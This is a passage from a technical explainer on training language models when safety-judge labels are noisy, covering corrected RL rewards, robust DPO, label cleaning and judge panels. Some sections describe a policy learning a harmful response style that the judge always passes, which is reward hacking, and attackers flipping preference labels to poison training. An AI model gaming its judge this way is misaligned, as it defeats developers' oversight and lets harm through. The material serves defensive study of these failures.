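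A pass now gives a reward of 0.8 / 0.75 = 1.07, and a flag gives −0.2 / 0.75 = −0.27. A harmless response earns 0.95 × 1.07 − 0.05 × 0.27 = 1 on average, and a harmful one earns 0.20 × 1.07 − 0.80 × 0.27 = 0. A perfect judge would give the same averages. Individual rewards are still wrong when the judge errs, since a harmful response that it misses earns 1.07 and a harmless one that it flags earns −0.27.

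As J shrinks, the corrected rewards become more extreme. If α and β are both 40%, J is 0.2, so a pass earns a reward of 3 and a flag earns −2. Harmless responses still average 1 and harmful ones 0, but the rewards for harmless responses have a standard deviation of 2.4, more than twice the difference in averages, which is what the policy has to learn from. In general, the variance is α(1 − α) / J² for harmless responses and β(1 − β) / J² for harmful ones. The correction increases the noise by the same factor, 1/J, as the difference in averages.

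This correction has no effect in GRPO. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) explains that subtracting the group's mean removes the shift by β, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor of 1 / J. The three responses about cleaning products had rewards of 1, 0 and 1, which gave advantages of +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. The corrected rewards of 1.07, −0.27 and 1.07 give the same advantages.

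El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the divisor as well. In one version they use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide. In the other they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have had without judge errors. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance due to judge errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

The new divisor can increase the effect of individual judge errors. In a group of eight harmless responses where the judge wrongly flags one, ordinary GRPO gives the flagged response an advantage of −2.65, while the corrected rewards and estimated divisor give it about −3.4.

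When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction for Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by 1 / J. If the developer also uses a KL penalty, this has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty's coefficient by J. In the earlier example, where J and the coefficient are both 0.5, either applying the correction or halving the coefficient would lower the final share of harmful responses from 3.9% to 1.5%. A developer should therefore compare the correction with a weaker penalty before attributing an improvement to the correction.

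### How much the corrected rewards helped

El Mansouri and colleagues first reversed correct rewards at random, at known rates, while training small models on mathematics with Dr. GRPO.

| Model and test | β, α | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
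| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every row, but for Qwen3-4B at the higher error rates it recovered only a quarter of the lost accuracy. Oddly, Llama-3.2-1B scored more than 5 points higher with corrected rewards than with error-free ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Differences between training runs could also explain the gain, and Gupta and Joshi list the study among those whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

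The experiments with real reward models give another reason to suspect large differences between runs. Trained with GRPO and one of these reward models, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with corrected rewards and the ordinary divisor, and 79.1% with both corrected rewards and the new divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that both changes are necessary. But by their own argument, correcting the rewards alone leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the first two scores should have been the same. They differ by 3.7 points, more than the full method's 2.7-point gain.

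Across the other real reward models, the gains with Dr. GRPO ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and from 0.1 to 1.5 points in coding. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but seeing them with several judges is encouraging.

How the researchers measured the error rates may limit how well the correction works in practice. They took correct answers, spoiled half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. A policy's own wrong answers may be much harder to recognise than these, in which case the estimate of β is too low. A developer who measures a safety judge's error rates on harmful text made from templates would have the same problem.

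Estimating J also takes many labels. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, when J is 0.75, about 1,560 labeled examples of each class are enough to estimate it to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. When J is 0.2, that number rises to about 21,900. For a safety judge, one of those classes is harmful responses, which can be very expensive to find.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a forward correction that needs only the error rate corresponding to α. Suppose a passed response gets a weight of α, here 0.05, and a flagged one gets −(1 − α), or −0.95. The average weight is then 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0 for a harmless response and 0.20 × 0.05 − 0.80 × 0.95 = −0.75 for a harmful one. The average update therefore makes harmful responses less likely, which leaves more probability for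 harmless ones. This holds for any β, as long as J is positive.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after normalisation because subtracting the group's mean would otherwise cancel these weights too. The backward and forward corrections both improved on uncorrected training, and the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. These false alarms were systematic, so the method can help somewhat even when its assumptions don't hold. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

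Cai and colleagues estimate the rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. A developer could similarly have people or a stronger judge recheck a sample of the responses that a safety judge flags, to track α as the policy changes. This would not measure β, because the sample excludes responses that the judge passed.

### Subtracting the flagged pile

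Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data needs a different form of the correction, because the model never sees the judge's labels. If the errors are random, the passed and flagged piles contain the same two kinds of text in different proportions. In the main example, harmful text makes up 2.3% of the passed pile and 64% of the flagged pile. Let c be the harmful share of the passed pile and f the harmless share of the flagged pile. Solving for the harmless text gives

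harmless text = [(1 − f) × passed − c × flagged] / (1 − c − f).

With c = 0.023 and f = 0.36, this is 1.037 × passed − 0.037 × flagged, where "passed" and "flagged" are the distributions of text in the two piles.

The formula is easier to apply one text at a time. Because the passed pile has 87,500 texts and the flagged pile has 12,500, the weights above amount to giving each passed text a weight of 1 and each flagged text a weight of −0.25. The 2,000 harmful texts that passed then cancel against the 8,000 that the judge flagged, since 2,000 − 0.25 × 8,000 = 0. The weight on a flagged text is −β / (1 − β), so it depends only on the miss rate. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes that in the related problem of learning from examples of one class plus a pile of unlabeled ones, the developer has to know the share of each class rather than the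 miss rate.

The cancellation works only if the harmful texts that passed resemble the ones the judge flagged. The earlier judge misses 10% of obvious harm and 90% of disguised harm. If 1,000 texts include 90 that are obviously harmful and 10 whose harm is disguised, the judge passes 9 of each kind and flags 81 obvious and 1 disguised. Its overall miss rate is 18%, so each flagged text gets a weight of −0.22. The obvious harm adds up to 9 − 17.8 = −8.8, and the disguised harm to 9 − 0.2 = 8.8. The total is zero, as intended, but the correction removes almost none of the disguised harm.

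Systematic false alarms are worse. If the judge has a 20% miss rate and flags 80 of every 100 harmless responses about household chemicals, deleting the flagged responses leaves the model 20 examples to learn from. The correction also trains against the 80 flagged responses, each with a weight of −0.25, so the topic's total weight is 20 − 0.25 × 80 = 0.

Negative weights also make training unstable, even when the judge's errors are random. The ordinary loss on a text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and the training updates shrink as p approaches 1. With a negative weight, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 0, and the updates don't shrink. In theory, similar harmful texts in the passed pile counteract this, because training raises their probability. In practice, almost every long text is unique and sits in only one pile, so the model can keep lowering the loss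 indefinitely by making flagged texts less likely, which damages its handling of ordinary language.

There are less extreme ways to use flagged text. The penalty −log(1 − Q) that Lu, Sinha and Varakantham used on harmful responses approaches zero as the response becomes unlikely, and the loss in *Shape it Up!* keeps the model close to its original behaviour on flagged passages. Neither removes leaked harm exactly on average, but both avoid a loss that can decrease without limit. None of the studies discussed here fine-tuned a language model with the two-pile correction.

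### Preference pairs with reversed labels

DPO converts the model's probabilities for two responses, relative to those of the original model, into a probability s that the chosen response is better. Its loss is −ln s. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pair has the same probability ε of carrying a reversed label, and apply the backward correction:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × (−ln s) − ε × (−ln(1 − s))] / (1 − 2ε).

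Here 1 − 2ε plays the part of J. An older remedy, label smoothing, looks almost the same but has a plus sign:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × (−ln s) + ε × (−ln(1 − s)).

The sign makes a large difference to training. With ε = 10%, the push that one pair gives towards its chosen response is:

| Model's probability for the labeled order, s | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
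| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Label smoothing stops raising the model's confidence in a label at 90% and lowers it if it goes higher. This limits the damage from any one wrong label, but it biases the model's confidence towards 50%. Robust DPO pushes the model towards each label harder than ordinary DPO does, whatever the model's confidence. Across many similar pairs, the few reversed ones push back much harder, and the average push equals that of ordinary DPO on correct labels. If 10% of labels are reversed and the model has 90% confidence in the right order, a correctly labeled pair pushes with 0.225 and a reversed one pushes back with 1.025, so the average push is 0.9 × 0.225 − 0.1 × 1.025 = 0.10. But when a mislabeled pair has no similar pairs to balance it, the model can become extremely confident in the wrong label, because the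 push never falls below 0.125.

With the correction, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels reversed. That factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are reversed and 5 when 40% are. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, reaching the same bound with 40% of labels reversed takes about 25 times as much data as with error-free labels.

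Chowdhury and colleagues recount that early work on DPO and on reinforcement learning from human feedback found some tolerance to noisy labels. They add that Mitchell proposed the smoothed version of DPO in 2023, and that Wang and colleagues successfully used the same loss to train a reward model. In their own experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed preference labels at random in a film-review task and in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Ordinary DPO got much worse when reversals were frequent, while robust DPO held up better than both ordinary and smoothed DPO.

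In *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic softened the labels from a harmlessness judge, a language model that chose the less harmful of two responses. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100% and poorly calibrated, so Anthropic limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses. A label of 60% has the same effect as label smoothing with ε = 40%, but Anthropic chose the range because it worked better, not because it had measured a 40% error rate in the labels.

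A single ε describes a real judge poorly. With α = 5%, β = 20% and independent errors, only 1.3% of labels are reversed in pairs with one harmless and one harmful response, after ties are dropped. Correcting for that hardly changes the loss. When the pair is a good answer and a refusal, and the good answer should win, false alarms reverse 5% of labels. That rises to 80% on household chemicals, where the judge flags 80% of good answers. Robust DPO requires ε to be below 50%, so it can't correct for that rate, and with a small overall ε it would strengthen the preference for refusing on that topic.

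### Flips chosen for their effect

A small number of reversed labels can do unusual damage if an attacker chooses which ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, look for a defence that does not depend on knowing the attacker's method. They study a simple kind of policy in which each response has a fixed list of features and the model learns only how much weight to give each one. For such a policy, reversing a pair shifts its gradient by a constant amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The size of the shift is

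impact = b × (length of the difference between the two responses' feature lists),

where b is DPO's setting for how strongly to stay near the original model. Since the impact does not depend on which response is marked as chosen, a developer can calculate it before training, even from data that an attacker has already altered.

The Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method identifies which labels are wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on three preference datasets, Trim-K helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs, and Soft-Trim-K kept more of the useful data.

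The theory supports trimming less than it seems to. With ordinary DPO, K reversed labels can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by the number of pairs. The paper's explicit upper bound for Trim-K contains that same term plus others, because deleting pairs also changes the gradient on correct data. Trimming therefore helps only when the deleted pairs contain little useful information that the remaining pairs lack, and the bound does not show when this is the case.

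A safety judge's errors may fall on influential pairs even though the judge is not an attacker. A full answer and a refusal probably differ more than two similar answers do, so a false alarm that ranks the refusal first could have a large effect. Trimming influential pairs would remove some of these errors, but also many of the correct examples that show a model when to answer and when to refuse.

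### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested forward correction in a case where its assumption fails. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions with answer keys taken from the same model's wrong answers. When they rechecked an earlier dataset of this kind, which had made reinforcement learning look very tolerant of errors, they found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and they removed these before training.

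Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on data where half of the answer keys were wrong. Neither it nor any of four other modified algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO on the same data, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys. A poor estimate of the error rate cannot explain forward correction's result, because Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. They did not test backward correction.

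Averaging the error rates across questions hides the effect of wrong keys. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer, so α is 100%. If the key matches a quarter of the model's wrong answers, β is 25% and J is −0.25. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. With equal numbers of both, the policy learns the right answer to half of the questions and its own most common mistake on the other half. The average J is 0.375, which would normally indicate slow but steady learning, and a correction based on the averages treats both halves alike.

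The training reward can hide this too. When all the answer keys were wrong, the policy earned 149% more reward on average than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the wrong answers in those keys.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences this kind of training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. A wrong label that the model would never write should therefore do less harm than one it is likely to write. It can still do some harm, though, because when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

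Human mistakes caused similar problems. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on repaired examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Forward correction did not recover this loss. Models trained on the originals with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the repaired examples, and one did significantly worse than it had without forward correction.

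When someone marks a harmless request as harmful, a safety reward wrongly reinforces refusing it. A model with earlier safety training may already lean towards refusing, and a correction based on the judge's average error rates would keep rewarding those refusals.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

None of the researchers discussed here tested an error-rate correction on a safety judge's mistakes. The reward experiments used mathematics, code and database queries, and in the preference experiments that included harmlessness data, the researchers reversed the labels artificially. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections from Cai and colleagues and from El Mansouri and colleagues have not been tried against a miss that the policy can exploit.

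There is little reason to expect these corrections to work in that case. For example, the earlier judge always passes one style of harmful response. Without correction, that style gets an average reward of 1 and harmless responses get 0.95. With the correction for α = 5% and β = 20%, the averages are 1.07 and 1. The harmful style still gets the higher reward, and the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.07.

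Measuring the error rates again during training would reveal the exploit, but it would not make the correction work. If the policy used the style so often that β rose to 90%, J would be 0.05. A pass would then be worth 2 and a flag −18, so one false alarm would cancel nine correct passes. A developer who sees β climb like this needs to stop training and fix the judge, because reweighting cannot restore the information its verdicts have lost.

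## Setting the threshold and repairing the labels

A developer who can't correct the training loss can still change the verdicts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Getting a second opinion or cleaning the labels can reduce both kinds, but only by adding information the judge didn't use.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose an item has probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of training on a harmful item and F the cost of losing a harmless one. Keeping the item costs pM on average, and dropping it costs (1 − p)F. Dropping it is therefore cheaper when

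p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should drop every example with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

In the earlier sample from a million responses, people found that 10% of the borderline group was harmful. Dropping the group removes 3,000 harmful responses and 27,000 harmless ones, so β falls from 25% to 6% and α rises from 0.8% to 3.6%. Because the developer loses nine harmless responses for each harmful one removed, dropping the group is worthwhile only if M is more than nine times F. The developer should therefore drop it if M/F is 19 and keep it if M/F is 4.

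The rule requires a true probability, and a guard's score may not be one. For example, a guard trained on data that was half harmful may give scores that are accurate for that mix. If only 1% of the developer's data is harmful, the odds implied by each score are 99 times too high. A score of 50% then means a 1% chance of harm, and a score of about 84% means a 5% chance. It is safer to have people label a sample from each score range and use the share they find harmful as the probability.

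### Deleting, replacing and penalising

The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged items. Deleting a harmless example often does little damage, as in Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, but replacing a good answer with a refusal trains the model to refuse when it should answer. If the replacement is correct, the model gets a useful example.

Suppose deleting a harmless example costs 1 unit, training on a harmful response costs 20, a mistaken refusal costs 10, and a correct refusal is worth 2. The cheapest choice is then:

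| Probability of harm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Keep the response |
| 5% to 82% | Delete it |
| Above 82% | Replace it with a refusal |

The numbers are invented, but whenever a mistaken refusal does much more harm than a deletion, the developer should delete many items that are too uncertain to replace with refusals. The calculation also assumes that a harmful response comes from a harmful request. If the request is harmless, a refusal is the wrong replacement even if the judge correctly labeled the response harmful.

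In reinforcement learning, misses can become more common as the policy learns to produce unsafe responses that the judge passes. This favours a stricter threshold, which helped stop the exploitation in Wong and colleagues' medical chat task. However, a stricter threshold may also push the policy towards refusing.

### The price of catching more harm

Researchers who study reward verifiers disagree about which judge to prefer. Gupta and Joshi report that some advise prioritising precision, while others advise maximising J. A verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so for a safety judge the first recommendation means keeping contamination low. The two can favour different thresholds, as in this example with 100,000 responses, 10% of them harmful:

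| | Main example | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, α | 5% | 40% |
| Miss rate, β | 20% | 5% |
| J | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Contamination, c | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Harmful responses passed | 2,000 | 500 |

The stricter threshold has lower contamination but also a lower J. It catches 1,500 more harmful responses but flags 31,500 more harmless ones, or 21 for each extra catch. A developer who only deletes flagged text might accept these extra false flags if a miss is very harmful, but one who replaces flagged answers with refusals probably shouldn't.

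Maximising J also assumes a cost ratio. The total cost is proportional to πβM + (1 − π)αF, but J weights α and β equally, which is right only when πM = (1 − π)F. Maximising J therefore counts one miss as much as nine false alarms when 10% of the data is harmful, and as much as 99 false alarms when 1% is harmful.

Before lowering the threshold, the developer should also check how much α would rise for harmless look-alikes and for each dialect.

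### A middle band

Some items are too uncertain to pass or flag automatically. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how its developers created a "controversial" label for them. They split the training data in half and trained a strict guard and a loose guard on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the other half of the data, and items on which the strict and loose guards disagreed became controversial. (The report says the strict guards had extra safe examples, but it also says that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive. One of these descriptions is probably reversed.)

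The extra label lets a developer choose between two boundaries. These are F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter guard:

| Benchmark | Trained without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails responses | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |

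On all five benchmarks, the two-label guard scores below the better mode and above the worse one. The Qwen Team's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, which gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average of 90.0 on English prompts. Using either mode throughout would give about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard. The middle label is therefore most useful to a developer who has enough labeled data to choose the right mode.

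The developer can also have people review the middle band. If a review costs H and the reviewer is always right, review is worthwhile when H is less than both pM and (1 − p)F. With M = 20, F = 10 and H = 2, that means reviewing items with a 10% to 80% chance of harm. If F is only 1, as it might be for deletion, review is never worthwhile, because H is greater than the loss from deleting a harmless item.

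Individual reviewers can't settle policy disputes, so the developer should decide each one once and apply the answer to all similar items.

### A second review of one side

Reviewing only the flagged items can correct false alarms with less work than checking everything. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this approach for mathematics in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and used two language models to recheck them. The two models agreed that 38.5% of the answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. Many of the false alarms came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

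These errors also wasted training. Early in reinforcement learning, the rule-based checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had found a correct answer at least once but learned nothing from it.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step take 6% longer. Another two-stage checker added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi also note that how often TinyV accepts wrong answers is unreported.

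One-sided review suits mathematics because rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Safety judges make both kinds of error, and rechecking only the responses they flag can only lower α and raise β. Suppose a second judge rechecks the 12,500 responses flagged in the main example, and it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones and passes 10% of the harmful ones. It restores 3,600 harmless responses to the data but also lets in 800 harmful ones, so α falls from 5% to 1% and β rises from 20% to 28%.

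If the same judge instead rechecks the 87,500 responses that passed, it catches 1,800 more harmful ones and wrongly flags 17,100 harmless ones. Under the weights used above, rechecking the flagged responses is better if the developer plans to replace them with refusals, because it recovers 4.5 harmless responses for each harmful one it releases, and a miss is only twice as bad as a mistaken refusal. If the developer plans to delete flagged responses, rechecking the passes may be better, because a miss is 20 times as bad as losing a harmless response.

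Both calculations assume that the second judge is as accurate on these responses as on others. In practice, a judge is more likely to mislabel a response that another judge has mislabeled.

### Why nine judges can carry two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine language models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

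k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The correlation between the judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. In three other tests, including one on preference pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a developer needs trusted labels to find that judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little.

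Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same problem on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together amounted to 1.37 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than the 71% they averaged individually. Eleven models of mixed strength amounted to 3.11 effective votes and reached 71.3% accuracy. In a test on another dataset, models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company, so choosing judges from several companies may not make them more independent.

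For a filter, the main concern is harm that every judge misses. If two judges each miss 20% of harmful responses and their misses have a correlation of r, both miss a share of

β² + rβ(1 − β).

This is 4% if the misses are independent and 13.6% if r is 0.6, the average error correlation of the three strongest models on the safety pairs.

A low correlation between judges doesn't guarantee a reliable panel either. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct labels in another dataset so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together. The panel's effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its accuracy on the pairs with the most agreement fell to 79%. A developer should therefore check the panel's accuracy against trusted labels as well as measuring the correlation between its judges.

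Using disagreement between judges to decide what people should review also creates a lot of work for them. In Kohli's main test, the questions on which any judge disagreed contained about 90% of the majority's errors but made up 68% of all the questions. Kohli cites an alternative by Jung and colleagues that uses a single judge's confidence to decide when to ask a person.

### Finding wrong labels from their neighbours

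Repeated human labeling is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten judgments for each of the two million comments in one public dataset cost roughly two million dollars. Their tool, Docta, looks for wrong labels by comparing each one with the labels on similar texts:

1. Docta turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It finds each text's two nearest neighbours and counts how often the three labels agree or differ.
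3. It finds the transition matrix and base rate that best explain those counts.
4. It ranks the texts by how well each label matches the labels of its neighbours.
5. It estimates how many labels in each class are wrong, then changes that many, starting with the worst matches.

The third step works because agreement between neighbours contains information about the error rates. Assume that a text and its two neighbours have the same true label and that their label errors are independent. Then

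share labeled harmful = (1 − π)α + π(1 − β)

share of pairs with both labeled harmful = (1 − π)α² + π(1 − β)²

share of triples with all three labeled harmful = (1 − π)α³ + π(1 − β)³.

In the main example, these shares are 12.5%, 6.6% and 5.1%. The developer can observe all three shares and solve for π, α and β, provided the labels are better than chance.

For the fourth step, suppose a text is labeled safe but 80% of its neighbours are labeled harmful. Its score is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.24. It would be 0.97 if the text were labeled harmful. If Docta estimates that 2.3% of the 87,500 safe labels are wrong, it changes the roughly 2,000 with the lowest scores.

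### Label errors in public safety datasets

Docta flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets. Seven of these are different labels for the same collection of online comments.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven labels | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

The two highest rates partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. Anthropic Harmless originally recorded which of two conversations was less harmful. The researchers split each pair and labeled the less harmful conversation "harmless", even though both could be harmful. When they kept the pairs together, Docta flagged only 5.4%. In the Red-Team data, they gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation, so a request for "help coming up with a plan" was labeled harmful.

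The cleaned labels were tested by training small classifiers. On BeaverTails, BERT's accuracy was 88.4% when trained and tested on the original labels and 92.1% when trained and tested on the cleaned ones. But cleaned labels may be easier to predict. On test items where the original and cleaned labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. That comparison may understate the benefit because it leaves out every item whose label Docta changed.

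A better test used 2,000 comments that people had checked. Training on cleaned labels raised BERT's F1 from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2. These results are for classifiers, and the study did not use the cleaned data to train a model that writes responses.

The human checks also show why a developer shouldn't accept the changes automatically. Docta suggested changing the labels of half of the 2,000 comments. People confirmed 415 of those 1,000 changes. These were 342 of the 903 changes from non-toxic to toxic and 73 of the 97 from toxic to non-toxic. By their judgment, accepting every change would have corrected 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong.

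A separate check of 200 comments was much more favourable, with label accuracy rising from 91.0% to 95.3%. But the annotator also read explanations from ChatGPT, which may have influenced the result.

Zhu and colleagues report that Docta detected 415 of the 604 errors that people found in the larger sample, or 69%. This overstates the share of errors it detected in the whole dataset, because half of the sample came from labels that Docta had flagged, which make up only about 5% of the dataset. The other 189 errors were among the 1,000 sampled labels that Docta had not flagged. Scaled to the whole dataset, these figures imply that Docta detected about 10% of the errors.

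Docta can still help people decide what to read, since the labels it flagged were about twice as likely to be wrong as the others. The researchers estimate that it can save about 90% of the work of finding toxic comments labeled non-toxic, assuming these make up 3% of the data. If errors are as common as people found in the sample, it would save closer to half of the work of finding wrong labels of either kind.

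### When similar texts need different labels

Docta's assumption that neighbouring texts share a true label can fail when one word changes whether a text is harmful. For example, "You should never post her home address" and "You should post her home address" may have similar embeddings but need different labels. If half of the texts were harmful and 5% of neighbouring pairs had different true labels, Docta would estimate that 2.6% of labels are wrong even if every label were correct. That is more than it found in some of the real datasets.

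Systematic errors are worse because they violate the assumption that errors are independent. The judge described earlier flags 80% of harmless answers about household chemicals, so most neighbours of a correctly passed answer have the wrong label, and Docta is likely to change the correct label to match them. Cleaning could raise the false-alarm rate on this topic from 80% to almost 100%.

Rare text is difficult for similar reasons. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains that a useful exception and a wrong label can look the same where data is sparse. In safety data, such exceptions might include text in an uncommon dialect and harmless text that resembles harmful text, both of which a judge already tends to flag. The paper also argues that when many similar examples are evenly split between two classes, none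 of them should count as mislabeled.

Before cleaning the labels, a developer can test the assumption that neighbouring examples share a true label by having people label a sample of neighbouring pairs and measuring how often the labels match. The sample should include look-alikes and responses that differ by a negation. If the labels often differ, the developer should use the cleaning tool only to choose items for review.

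### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for errors with a classifier instead of neighbours. The developer trains the classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict labels for the rest. A label is suspicious if the classifier gives it a low probability. The method also estimates how often each class is mistaken for another by counting the examples where the classifier confidently predicts a class other than the given label.

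*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods for finding label errors, including confident learning and SimiFeat, an earlier neighbour method from some of Docta's developers. Across 16 datasets with artificial errors, SimiFeat was the best at finding the errors and confident learning was the worst. But classifiers trained after cleaning with SimiFeat were usually no better than those trained without cleaning.

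The results for a dataset of hateful tweets show how much the type of error matters. The table gives the F1 of classifiers trained after each method removed the labels it flagged.

| Errors added | No cleaning | Confident learning | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Uniform | 71.3 | 53.8 | 73.2 |
| Dependent on the true class | 77.7 | 49.8 | 67.4 |
| Dependent on the text | 68.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |

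Confident learning did better only when errors depended on the text, the kind of error closest to a safety judge's mistakes. This result comes from one dataset, and Goswami and colleagues did little tuning, so it doesn't establish which method to use. Like the neighbour method, confident learning can miss systematic errors, because its classifier can learn them from the judge's labels.

### Spending a fixed labeling budget

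Measuring error rates requires random sampling, but targeted labeling is usually better for repairing the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy learned from its own majority answers. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

A reasonable order for a developer with a few thousand labels is:

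1. **Settle the policy.** Have several people label a small set of disputed cases, then write rules for the disagreements that recur. Later labels are worth little if the policy changes.
2. **Measure the judge.** Label random items within each score group to estimate α and β and to turn scores into probabilities. Keep some of these labels out of training so that they can test any repair.
3. **Check flags that would teach something.** Start with harmless-looking requests whose answers would become refusals, and with request labels that control rewards. In the main example, 36% of flagged responses are harmless but only 2.3% of passed ones are harmful, so each label finds an error about 16 times as often in the flagged pile.
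4. **Search the passed items.** Concentrate on borderline scores, severe kinds of harm and items on which dissimilar judges disagree. If a miss costs more than about 16 times as much as a false alarm, do this before checking flags.
5. **Review the cleaning tool's suggestions.** Have a person confirm each change, and check a sample of the labels that the tool left alone.

The developer should hold back enough of the budget to repeat the second step when a new model starts writing the responses.

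## Testing the trained model when the test also uses a judge

After filtering the data and repairing the labels, a developer still has to test whether the trained model refuses harmless requests or produces harmful responses. People can't read enough responses to check this on their own, so the test usually relies on a judge as well. If the same judge filtered the data, the test is least reliable on the kinds of responses that the judge misjudged during filtering.

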